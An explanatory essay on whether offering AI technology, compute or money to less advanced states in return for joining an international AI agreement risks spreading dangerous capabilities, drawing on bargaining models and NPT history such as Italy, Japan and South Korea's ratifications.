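# Offering AI technology to less advanced states in return for joining an international agreement, and the risk that it spreads dangerous capabilities

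## What is being offered, to which states, and what could go wrong?

Under an international agreement on dangerous AI, states would accept limits on building or spreading AI systems able to cause large-scale harm, whether through misuse or because people lose control of them. No binding agreement of this kind exists. Many proposals for one would offer chips, access to models or money to states with less advanced AI in return for joining. Some of these incentives would also help a state build the systems that the agreement restricts.

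Suppose a state has cheap electricity but no AI developers of its own. A richer member of the agreement offers to pay for a data centre there, fill it with specialised AI chips and train local engineers to run it, if the state accepts the limits and admits inspectors. The state joins and keeps every rule for three years. Then a new government gives notice that it is leaving, sends the inspectors home and keeps the building, the chips and the engineers. If the agreement allowed withdrawal and did not require equipment to be returned, the state has broken no promise. The other members have paid for three years of restraint by a state that probably could not have built a dangerous system in that time anyway, and it is now better able to build one. The gain may be modest, because the chips are three years old and spare parts may stop coming.

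From here on, a party is a state that has accepted an agreement's obligations, and a non-party is one that never accepted them or has withdrawn. A side benefit is anything of value that a state receives for joining or staying, beyond the agreement's reduction of risk. The departing state in the example gained latent capability, which is the means to build a prohibited technology soon after deciding to, without having built it yet.

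### Why frontier states might want the others inside

Frontier states are those that host the developers of the most capable AI models, at present chiefly the United States and China. The Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes China as the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. By that count, the other 191 members of the United Nations are less advanced states, meaning that they cannot now build frontier AI with their own resources. They include rich countries such as Germany and Canada, since the label does not depend on wealth.

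An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would therefore cover most frontier development today. One reason to offer other states technology for joining is that the list of developers may grow. Methods spread, and some companies publish their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, run and modify a copy. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of a longer study from the research institute GovAI, mentions hundreds of millions of downloads of open-source models across more than 150 countries. Most of those models are harmless, and downloading one does not make a country a frontier developer, but a state that starts from someone else's weights can skip much of the original training.

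Developers can also move to escape strict limits at home. They need only a host country with land, electricity and a permissive government, and they may be able to rent computing power there instead of building data centres. The United States already acts on this concern with regard to China. On 16 November 2026, its Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This export control has no treaty behind it, so it depends on American leverage over the chips. An agreement that included the host states would oblige their governments to check who is renting computing power.

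A trading hub with lax customs can also import chips lawfully and resell them to a buyer the manufacturer would have refused. Any scheme to count chips needs that hub's records.

Less advanced states can also provide votes and enforcement. A new UN institution would need support from a membership that consists almost wholly of such states, and once it existed it would need governments willing to open data centres to inspectors and to stop shipments. Even governments without an AI laboratory can close their markets. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asks every country to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. That threat would put pressure on companies if it came from a large market, but very little if it came from a small one.

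These reasons do not apply equally to all 191. A Gulf state such as the United Arab Emirates has the capital and energy to host a large project soon, and might become a developer by hiring talent. It can already pay for much of what an agreement would offer it. India has engineers and a very large market. It hosted an international AI summit in February 2026 and has an AI Safety Institute, so it can bargain over both hardware and how the rules define a dangerous system. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), another Indian opinion column, notes that the country has consistently argued against any governance that would freeze the gap in capability. A low-income state with neither capital nor a pool of specialists will not build a frontier model in the near future, whatever it signs. It can contribute a vote, a customs service and territory to an agreement.

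One subsidised data centre would therefore mean a lot to the low-income state and rather little to the Gulf state, although the Gulf state's absence would probably hurt the agreement more. For that reason alone, making the same offer to all less advanced states looks like a poor fit.

### Development resources, access and money

Benefit sharing means efforts to widen international access to AI's economic or social gains, and much of it is unconditional. Clare and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for it. Some people want faster and more inclusive growth. Others want technological self-determination, so that most of the world does not come to depend on foreign systems it has no say over. Analysts in leading AI states often have geopolitical aims, one of which is to draw countries into international safety standards by making access to AI benefits depend on adopting common rules.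 This requirement, called conditionality, makes a shared benefit a side benefit of an agreement.

The same summary divides what states or companies could share into three kinds:

- **Development resources** are the inputs for making and running AI. They include compute (the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run models), training for specialists, datasets, and information about how developers train their models. Several states could pool compute much as they pool equipment for particle physics at CERN, or a government could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries.
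- **Access to systems** means the use of finished models and applications. A company can charge less in low-income regions, and a frontier state can offer export finance to foreign buyers.
- **Money** means a share of the proceeds. Companies might give away profits above some threshold, or an international fund might hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends abroad.

Recipients and suppliers rank these options differently. Development resources do the most for self-determination but raise the most serious security concern, because they have both civilian and military uses. Access is easier to arrange, but someone has to guard against malicious users. Money gives the recipient the most freedom to choose, though Clare and colleagues expect it to be hard to implement and doubt that it would satisfy a government that wants to help develop the technology. Money also carries a security risk,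 because the recipient can spend it on chips if anyone will sell them.

The danger of spread depends less on these categories than on whether the supplier keeps control of the technology. A data centre on the recipient's soil and an account with a foreign cloud provider both provide compute, but if relations break down, the provider can close the account, while the data centre stays where it is. Similarly, a government may use an advanced model through the supplier's servers or receive a copy of the weights, which nobody can reliably recall. Arrangements that keep the model or the compute on the supplier's machines are called hosted access, and they let the supplier monitor use and cut it off.

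A supplier that can cut off a recipient's access can also threaten to do so. Clare and colleagues list this dependence among the main drawbacks for states that seek self-determination, though they note that a frontier state may see it as an advantage. They also raise a doubt about whether side benefits can work at all. Prices for advanced models are falling quickly and open models are free to download, so markets may deliver much of the benefit without any programme. A state's outside option is what it can expect if it refuses the agreement or leaves it. If that already includes cheap access to good models, an offer of access gives the state little reason to sign.

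### Non-joiners, cheats and leavers

Clare and colleagues warn in their summary that wider access to advanced systems and development resources could spread high-risk capabilities, with consequences including surveillance, bioweapons development, sharper competition and less careful development. They add that governance can reduce this effect somewhat. How much depends on the recipient's relationship to the agreement when something goes wrong, and three cases should be considered separately.

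In one case, the recipient never joins the agreement. This can happen in several ordinary ways. A frontier state may train engineers or ship equipment as a sign of good faith during negotiations that then fail. It may share benefits for reasons of development or trade, without seeking an agreement. Or a supplier outside the agreement may sell to a state that has turned the agreement down. The recipient then owes nothing under the agreement and inspectors have no right to enter, so any control has to come from the contract of sale or from the technology itself.

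A party may also cheat by secretly using its new data centre to train a model above the permitted limits, or by passing chips, weights or know-how to another state or a private group. The agreement's safeguards against this are inspections, technical limits and legal duties meant to keep transferred technology to its agreed use. The difficulty is that inspectors have to notice misuse early enough for other governments to respond, and those governments have to be willing to do so. Passing technology on is probably harder to detect than misuse on site, because a file can be copied without anything going missing.

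The state in the opening example did neither of these things. It withdrew openly, and even perfect inspection would have found nothing wrong before it left. The risk in such a case depends on what the state can still use once the supplier stops cooperating. Hardware remains usable for some years, weights indefinitely, and the engineers' experience for as long as they stay in the field. The state also keeps any cash already paid, but it loses hosted access. A transfer can be quite safe against cheating, because inspectors are on site every week, and still be dangerous if the recipient leaves.

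### AI diplomacy in late 2026

The usual model for exchanging technology for restraint is the nuclear non-proliferation system. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, the five recognised nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament, and all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear uses and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

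Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made that comparison in September 2026. On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by political leaders. The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

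Twenty-two leaders signed the statement at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission (two were from Finland). Most are European, but the list also includes Australia, Canada, Singapore, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, so it covers both rich and poor states that are less advanced in AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and The Tribune reports that India, Japan and South Korea did not either. The statement is not binding and creates no agency. It says that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and that countries in all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. It attaches no conditions to either aim and does not offer chips or models.

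On 9 November, France issued its own declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September statement as groundwork and commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the text too weak.

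The American position is the largest obstacle to anything stronger. In September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the General Assembly, by Aguirre's account, and his science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control at the Security Council, according to The Indian Express. Washington's alternative is a White House accord that six American companies signed on 29 September, with four voluntary commitments on internal controls, internal oversight, outside assessment and reporting to the board. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the document leaves room for later legislation. That would be domestic law, and other states would have no say in it.

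The administration has been more willing to talk with China. When Xi Jinping visited Washington on 23–25 September, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, although The Tribune notes that it was unclear which incidents would warrant a call. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this would not affect the competition for supremacy. In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times found no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

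On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi, "the two of us", would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that no details followed on what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. At the same briefing he said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country. Taken literally, that would prevent American companies from building the data centre in the opening example, and it is hard to reconcile with any plan to win states over with compute. But it was a remark to the press, and its effect will depend on what rules follow.

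As of late November 2026, there was no agreement for a less advanced state to join, and technology was moving through ordinary supply deals. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and presents AI as a development right. A column in The Indian Express says many developing countries find this attractive, and advises India to join any open framework but to support oversight only in return for fair access to compute and models. Under that approach, the less advanced state sets the condition, and the frontier states have to decide whether its membership is worth granting that access.

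## When does a side benefit make joining worthwhile?

If the parties to an agreement on dangerous AI refrain from building a system that people might lose control of, governments outside the agreement are safer too. They get this benefit without paying to monitor their data centres, admitting inspectors or giving up the development that the agreement forbids. Economists call this free riding. A government that considers only its own interests may therefore stay out of an agreement that it is glad to see others sign.

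The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, which no world government can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his model, such a treaty could hold many members only when cooperation achieved little more than the states would have achieved separately. When cooperation could achieve much more, the incentive to free ride was too strong and only a few states stayed in.

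Negotiators can try to make joining more attractive by paying states to join, by penalising those that stay out, usually through trade, or by reserving some benefit for members. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus, another economist, described a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members, which gives states a reason to join. In his simulations, modest tariffs sustained a wide membership at moderate carbon prices, while a club without penalties achieved very little. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, combined payments with trade restrictions.

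An AI agreement could reserve chips for its members. A state gets the safety that other states' restraint provides whether or not it joins, but manufacturers can refuse to sell it hardware. Offering chips is a benefit to a state that could not buy advanced ones before. Cutting off non-members that used to buy them freely is a penalty, even if the treaty text presents access as a privilege of membership. Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues (2025) list coercion among the problems in their study of benefit sharing for GovAI, since a powerful state could use the benefits to push a weaker one into policies that run against its interests.

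### The condition for joining

A simple inequality sets out what a side benefit has to achieve. A state that cares only about its own material costs and gains will join if

B − M ≥ pV − C − S

On the left, B is the value of the side benefit to the state and M is the cost of complying, including inspections and any harmless projects that the rules happen to block. The right-hand side is the state's outside option. There, p is the chance that a national programme to build a dangerous system would succeed, V is what success would be worth to the government, C is the cost of the programme and S is the penalty for staying out. The other states' restraint does not appear, because the state enjoys it either way and it cancels. (It would not cancel for a state so important that the agreement would collapse without it.)

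Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration and in arbitrary units, that V = 100, p = 0.10, C = 4, S = 1 and M = 2. The programme has an expected value of 10 and costs 4, and staying out brings a penalty of 1, so staying out is worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. Membership costs 2, so the side benefit must be worth at least 5 + 2 = 7 for joining to match staying out.

Suppose that the benefit is a data centre, and that owning it raises the programme's chance of success, p, to 0.20. The state's outside option rises to 15, and the benefit must be worth 17 to keep the state in the agreement. Hosted access, or cash that the state does not spend on AI development, leaves p unchanged, so it only needs to be worth 7. A government might value the data centre at 12 and hosted access at 8, and so ask for the data centre, but only hosted access would be enough to keep it in the agreement.

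The supplier's position is worse than that, because equipment already delivered gives a state no reason to stay. The state can leave and keep it. The 17 units of benefit must come from things that would stop if the state left, such as spare parts, new chips and continued access to models. The data centre may also reduce the programme's costs, and each unit taken off C raises the required benefit by one.

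The inequality needs a small correction for states with poor prospects. If p is 0.01, a programme would return 1 and cost 4, and no sensible government would start it. Its outside option is then simply the penalty of 1, so a benefit of 1 is enough to cover the compliance cost of 2. If a data centre raises that state's chance by the same 0.10, a programme becomes worth having for the first time. Keeping V, C, S and M the same for both states gives these results:

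| Case | p | Net value of a programme | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable state with hosted access | 0.10 | 6 | 7 |
| Capable state after receiving hardware | 0.20 | 16 | 17 |
| Low-income state with hosted access | 0.01 | None | 1 |
| Low-income state after receiving hardware | 0.11 | 7 | 8 |

Whether a real data centre would add anything like 0.10 to a state's chances is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the chips, the people and the kind of dangerous system.

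The inequality also omits several things that governments care about, such as the risk of AI accidents. If success would bring 100 but also a 5% chance of an accident costing the state 1,000, V falls to 50 and the benefit needed falls from 7 to 2. Persuading a government that the danger is real could therefore do as much as a fairly generous payment. Prestige may raise the benefit needed, since a government may value a national programme as a symbol or resent rules that leave others permanently ahead. A government that expects a rival neighbour to build a dangerous system may have a stronger desire for its own, or may become keener on an agreement that would stop them both.

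Cash leaves p unchanged only if the recipient cannot or will not use it to build capability. A poor government that could not have raised the 4 needed for a programme can fund one after receiving 7.

### Standard terms and special deals

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) derives a similar condition for nuclear weapons. In its model, each state without nuclear weapons has one local rival. Such a state will give up the bomb only if it receives at least as much as the bomb would be worth to it in that rivalry, minus the cost of building the bomb and the penalty for refusing the treaty. This amount is the same whether or not the rival joins, because Verdier assumes that the advantage a state gains by having the bomb against an unarmed rival equals the loss it avoids by having the bomb against an armed one. If the two differed, the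 rival's decision would matter.

He adds a second condition, for keeping a state from cheating after it joins. Without the separate compliance cost, a payment of 5 would persuade the capable state above to join. If inspectors then miss half of all cheats, the penalty for those they catch must be at least 7. If they miss four in five, it must be at least 25. The supplier could make up for poor inspection with a larger payment instead of a larger penalty, because a state caught cheating loses the payment.

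Verdier mainly wants to explain why a regime would offer most states the same terms and a few states something extra. A single treaty saves negotiating costs but gives more than necessary to every state that would have joined for less. Separate deals avoid this excess but cost more to negotiate. Suppose ten states would join for benefits worth 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 10, and each negotiation costs the founders 3. A single treaty must give every state 10 for all ten to join, so it costs 103 including negotiation. Ten separate deals cost 85. A treaty that offers every state 4, which is enough for the first four, plus six deals that top up the rest, costs 82.

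The founders may also leave out states whose membership is worth less to them than the side benefit and negotiation it would require. If they value each membership at 12, they will leave out the tenth state, because its side benefit and negotiation would total 13. In Verdier's model, they also penalise the states they leave out, because without a penalty others would hold out for more.

He finds this pattern in the NPT's record. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco joined quickly on the standard terms. South Korea needed individual pressure and reassurance. When it announced that it would buy a plutonium separation plant from France, Washington blocked the purchase by threatening to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promising to maintain its military presence in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

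Verdier also tested the argument statistically, using the dates when countries ratified the treaty. In a given year, other things being equal, a state in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour had a 41% lower rate of ratification than one without. A formal defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union was associated with a 71% higher rate, except in the Rio Pact, the defence treaty of the Americas, whose members tended to ratify later for reasons he cannot readily explain. Wealthier states also tended to ratify later, which fits the idea that states able to afford a bomb ask for more. American aid had a tiny positive association with ratification, but the United States gave aid for many reasons, so we can infer little from this about what a payment tied to membership would have achieved. These results are all associations, and the guarantees may not have caused earlier ratification,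 because the states that sought them may have been those that already meant to stay non-nuclear.

Verdier's model supports making unequal offers for AI. A low-income state might accept standard terms such as training and subsidised access to AI models. A state with capital, energy and a serious rival would probably want a negotiated package, and security guarantees may matter more to it than computing power. Such packages could cause resentment, because the states that are hardest to persuade receive the most. A government that foresees this has a reason to exaggerate its interest in a weapon or in frontier AI. The model excludes such bluffing by assuming that everyone knows every state's costs. It also assumes that states believe the founders' promises and threats.

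### Promises that either side may break

Recipients may doubt that the benefits will last. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) examines deals in which a state receives concessions for not building nuclear weapons. If building is too expensive, or if a rival could credibly threaten to attack first, the state does not build and the rival has no need to offer concessions. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the state accepts. The deal can last without a court to enforce it, because the state will start building if the concessions stop. Both sides also benefit from keeping to the deal because they can share the saving from not building, which is 4 in the example above.

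A deal of this kind depends on the state remaining able to build. Spaniel (2016) points out in *Bargaining Over the Bomb* that a state that expects to lose the ability has a reason to build while it still can. Its rival would like to promise lasting concessions, but the state knows they will stop once the threat has gone. Something similar could happen with AI if frontier systems came to require far more chips than a less advanced state could buy. Suppose our capable state's chance of success falls from 0.10 to 0.05 within a few years. The benefit needed to keep it in the agreement then falls from 7 to 2, and the supplier will be tempted to cut the benefit to match. A state that foresees the cut may demand more at the start or begin a programme at once.

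Spaniel gives uncertainty as another reason deals fail. A supplier that does not know how capable a state is may make a modest offer that would satisfy most states of that kind, and accept some risk that this one will refuse and build weapons. He also finds that making weapons more expensive to build often improves outcomes, sometimes even for the state that would build them. This is surprising, since the higher cost weakens that state's bargaining position, but the gain presumably comes from deals that would otherwise have failed. Export controls on chips might have a comparable effect in AI, although the governments subject to them are unlikely to welcome them.

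The supplier also faces a risk, because the recipient may take the benefit and leave. A large payment at the start is the riskiest arrangement, since the recipient gets everything it was promised before it has shown much restraint. Small annual payments protect the supplier better, but the recipient then bears the risk that they will stop. Hosted access has the same drawback for the recipient, while a data centre on the recipient's soil shifts the risk back to the supplier. Benefits that are safer for the supplier to give thus tend to be less reliable for the recipient.

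*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post about how the United States might use benefit sharing, suggests ways to make such promises more believable. The two sides could proceed in small, reversible steps, or place valuable resources in escrow, which a government would forfeit if it broke the agreement. Outside inspectors could check whether the supplier delivers and whether the recipient complies. A record of kept promises would also help.

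Reversible steps suit a state that already has a programme. The post gives the example of China halting its most advanced development without dismantling it, so it could restart if Washington broke its word. A low-income state has no programme to restart, so it would have to rely on escrow or a third party. A supplier might, for instance, pay several years of computing charges into a fund that an international bank controls. The supplier could still cut off access to its own models, but the state could use the money to buy computing power elsewhere.

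These measures may all fail if one country gets far enough ahead. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that very advanced AI might let its owner break almost any commitment with few consequences. Other governments might then refuse even deals whose terms they like, and simply expecting such an advantage could be enough to make them refuse.

### Sharing technology in a race

Transferring technology can make the supplier's promise more credible, because the recipient can still compete if the supplier stops supplying it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft published by GovAI, analyzes this with a mathematical model of two states pursuing AI, one ahead of the other. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and may produce transformative AI, which rewards the first state to reach it and harms the other. Neither state knows how many steps remain. Research also causes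 random accidents that hurt both states.

Under the deal in the model, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it keeps that discovery and hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader withholds technology or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and both states go back to pursuing their own interests, which usually means a race. While the deal lasts, the leader is sure to finish first and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only one state is experimenting.

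How far apart the two states are determines whether both will accept:

- If the immediate benefits of ordinary AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the deal or give up without one.
- If those benefits are moderate and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader three or more ahead sees no need to share. Both accept only when the gap is two.
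- If ordinary AI is valuable enough, no gap produces a deal, because the leader will not share and the laggard will not stop.

Higher stakes can therefore make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing in that example from 4 to 1, the leader refused to share at any gap, because avoiding a race was no longer worth sharing its technology.

In the model, the leader can also pay money instead of sharing technology. The laggard then learns nothing new, the gap widens, and the most the leader is willing to pay keeps falling. If the leader will eventually be able to stop paying without provoking a race, the laggard wants to resume research before then. The leader expects this and wants to stop paying even earlier, and repeating this reasoning can make the deal fail on its first day. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough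 is probably far off. Under other assumptions the money deal holds, and in some cases it is the only deal that does.

Stafford and Trager mention letting the laggard use technology without learning how it works, but do not model it. Such hosted access would probably resemble cash, since it would do little to keep the recipient in the race. If so, the kind of benefit that meets the participation condition with the smallest transfer is also among the easiest for the supplier to withdraw.

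When the breakthrough is probably many steps away, or accidents are likely or costly, the laggard may prefer to comply even if the leader cannot observe its research at all. But the model relies on generous assumptions. Knowledge advances through a single sequence of steps, so the leader can always choose an older one to share, and technology that the leader has already tested causes no accidents when the laggard uses it. There is no third state that the laggard could pass the technology to, and neither side can attack or sabotage the other.

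The model fits a state such as India or the United Arab Emirates better than a low-income one. Most of the 191 less advanced states are so far behind that a leader would have no competitive reason to offer them technology for joining. It might still want to share with them if their experiments could cause accidents abroad. In the model, the leader shares across any gap if accidents would do enough harm.

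### When catching up makes a race more dangerous

A deal that keeps the gap constant differs greatly from a transfer that lets the recipient catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, examines what happens when a laggard catches up. In its model, two states gradually learn about a powerful technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it. Deploying the most capable version a state knows how to build raises its chance of winning the race, but also the chance of a disaster that harms both states. A state that knows more can deploy the same capability more safely. The model assumes both governments would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster, and the paper calls the harm from losing "enmity".

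When enmity between the states is moderate, or the lagging state's version of the technology works poorly, that state waits because it has too little to gain from gambling on unsafe technology. If it catches up, it takes the gamble too, and the overall risk of disaster rises. If enmity is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe, and narrowing the gap between them does no harm.

The result reverses when the laggard is a bitter enemy and already fairly capable. Such a laggard will deploy while it is behind, because cutting corners on safety is its only good chance of winning. Catching up lets it compete with a safer version, so the overall risk falls. For this to happen, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge must also be risky enough that a state that has caught up prefers the safer version, but not so risky that a laggard that is still behind does not deploy at all.

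This model has no treaties or transfers, and the laggard catches up only through its own research, so applying it to side benefits is an inference. A large transfer to a friendly state with modest capability seems to be the case where narrowing the gap adds danger. The case for helping a laggard catch up is strongest when the laggard is a hostile and capable rival, the recipient a supplier would least want to help. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading the model as general advice to widen or narrow gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deployment may work better.

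Even sharing safety techniques can increase the total risk of disaster in the model. In an example with low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above that level the laggard can hold back, and above about 20% the leader can too. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each attempt safer but lead to more attempts, and the total risk would rise. A larger improvement would avoid this problem. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until these reduce the danger substantially.

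*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a less reassuring model of close races. Races in the model are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. When states in it learn a rival's true capability, they compete less if the gap is wide but cut safety sharply to win if it is narrow. An inspection system that came with a technology transfer would reveal this kind of information, so its effect on a race would depend partly on what the inspectors found.

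## Did side benefits bring states into earlier technology agreements?

Bargaining models can show when a side benefit should be large enough to bring a state into an agreement, but not whether any government has joined one for that reason. Proposals for AI often assume that some have. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements, including the lesson that agreements share benefits to encourage participation. Its examples are the IAEA's support for nuclear energy and the support for peaceful chemistry from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The paper does not examine whether any state joined to get that support.

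Membership figures cannot show whether side benefits persuaded states to join, because a state may join when the rules forbid something it never wanted to do, or when an ally insists. The dates on which states joined and their governments' private explanations are better evidence.

### The nuclear promise

In Article IV of the NPT, all parties pledge to help the peaceful use of nuclear energy by exchanging materials, equipment and technology (Lee and Nacht 2020). States promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for this help, a trade that diplomats often call the grand bargain. Almost every state has accepted it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, counts 185 parties without nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, lists only five states outside the treaty: India, Pakistan, Israel, South Sudan and North Korea, which joined and later withdrew.

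However, Article IV is vague about the reward for joining. The treaty text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), requires a new party to start negotiating its inspection agreement no later than the day it joins. But Article IV sets no deadline or amount for the help, and it does not require any supplier to sell a particular reactor to a particular state.

The treaty also did not reserve the help for its members. For its first two decades, a supplier could sell to a non-party as long as the items sold were open to inspection, even if the rest of that country's nuclear programme was not. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides training and equipment for purposes such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. Any state that belongs to the IAEA qualifies, so a government can get this kind of help without joining the NPT or giving up nuclear weapons.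 India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but have never joined the NPT.

*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020), a history of nuclear diplomacy in the 1970s, cites two studies that found little sign that states traded promises not to build nuclear weapons for civilian technology. Fuhrmann (2009) concluded that membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on average made no difference to whether a state received civilian nuclear technology, or even made a cooperation agreement with a supplier less likely. Swango (2014) used diplomatic documents and found that the negotiators had no shared understanding that they were making such a trade. Lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) dispute the popular view that the treaty rests equally on peaceful technology, non-proliferation and disarmament. They describe this view as diplomatically convenient and argue that it hides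 a conflict between the fear of weapons spreading to more states and the fear of the superpowers' arms race, both of which lay behind the negotiations.

The grand bargain also cannot explain by itself why one state joined at once and another waited twenty years, because Article IV has not changed since 1970. Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, a chapter of a book on the non-proliferation regime, finds that states joined when the regime looked effective, judging by its membership, inspections, enforcement and record of cooperation. Governments did not want to give up nuclear weapons without some assurance that others would do the same. In his data, the regime's apparent effectiveness explains changes in membership over time better than American pressure does. If he is right, strict inspections can attract members as well as deter them, and an agreement might gain more from good verification than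 from larger side benefits.

Defence guarantees may also have mattered. Way and Sasikumar (2004), also cited by O'Mahoney, considered how a dangerous neighbourhood and a defence pact together might affect a state's decision to ratify. Verdier argued that some states needed special rewards or threats from the superpowers. Many other states had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. They had so little at stake that help too small to sway other governments was enough to secure their cooperation. When the parties met in 1995 to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, for example, American diplomats gave Pacific island governments air tickets to New York, hotel bookings and instructions on how to vote.

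Ukraine inherited Soviet nuclear warheads in 1991 and joined the NPT in December 1994, after negotiating a package of benefits. Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power reactors in return for the warheads, the United States helped pay for dismantling, and both countries and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances. These benefits were clearly connected to Ukraine's decision to join, although nobody can say which part of the package was decisive. Russia broke its assurance when it seized Crimea in 2014, and a government weighing a similar offer today would know that.

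### When suppliers made fuel conditional

Italy, Japan and South Korea provide the best evidence that civilian technology itself brought states into the NPT. All three had signed the treaty but not ratified it when India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it peaceful. O'Mahoney's archival research shows that the test first made ratification harder, because opponents in Rome and Tokyo could argue that the treaty was failing. Nixon had ordered his officials in 1969 not to press other countries to ratify, but the test led the United States and Canada to start using their nuclear exports as leverage.

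Italy wanted more nuclear power after the oil embargo of 1973, and the head of its state electricity company asked Washington to help finance an expansion that included four plants. American officials hinted that credit and fuel would be easier to get once Italy ratified the treaty. Canada was blunter, promising during Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's visit to Rome in March 1975 to consider Italy's request for uranium only after it had ratified. Italian officials sought a waiver that would give Italy the inspection arrangements suppliers required without joining the treaty, but their partners refused. Italy ratified within two months of Trudeau's visit. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told one of his ambassadors that the country needed uranium and that its Western suppliers had made deliveries conditional on ratification.

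In January 1972, Nixon told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that Japan could take its time over ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep any potential enemy concerned. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, repeated this advice in private and reversed it only after India's 1974 nuclear test. By then Washington had also offered reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had joined the treaty. Japanese opponents of the treaty cited those offers as proof that Japan could get fuel without ratifying. Their argument weakened when the United States demanded inspection of every nuclear facility in Egypt and Israel, and when the main exporting states began to coordinate their controls in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government representative told the Japanese parliament that stricter rules for non-parties would harm the country's nuclear power industry.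 Japan ratified the treaty in June 1976.

Many scholars, including Verdier, credit American pressure for South Korea's ratification. O'Mahoney shows that Canada applied pressure earlier. The Canadian cabinet decided in December 1974 that South Korea would have to ratify before it could buy a Canadian power reactor, and the foreign minister stated this condition in a letter on 6 January 1975. Korean ministers agreed on 23 January to recommend ratification. By 26 February, a Canadian diplomat in Seoul had heard in confidence that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify. The American measure that other scholars cite, a Senate resolution to hold up a loan for a different reactor, dates from 7 March. South Korea ratified in April, but its secret weapons programme continued until December 1976.

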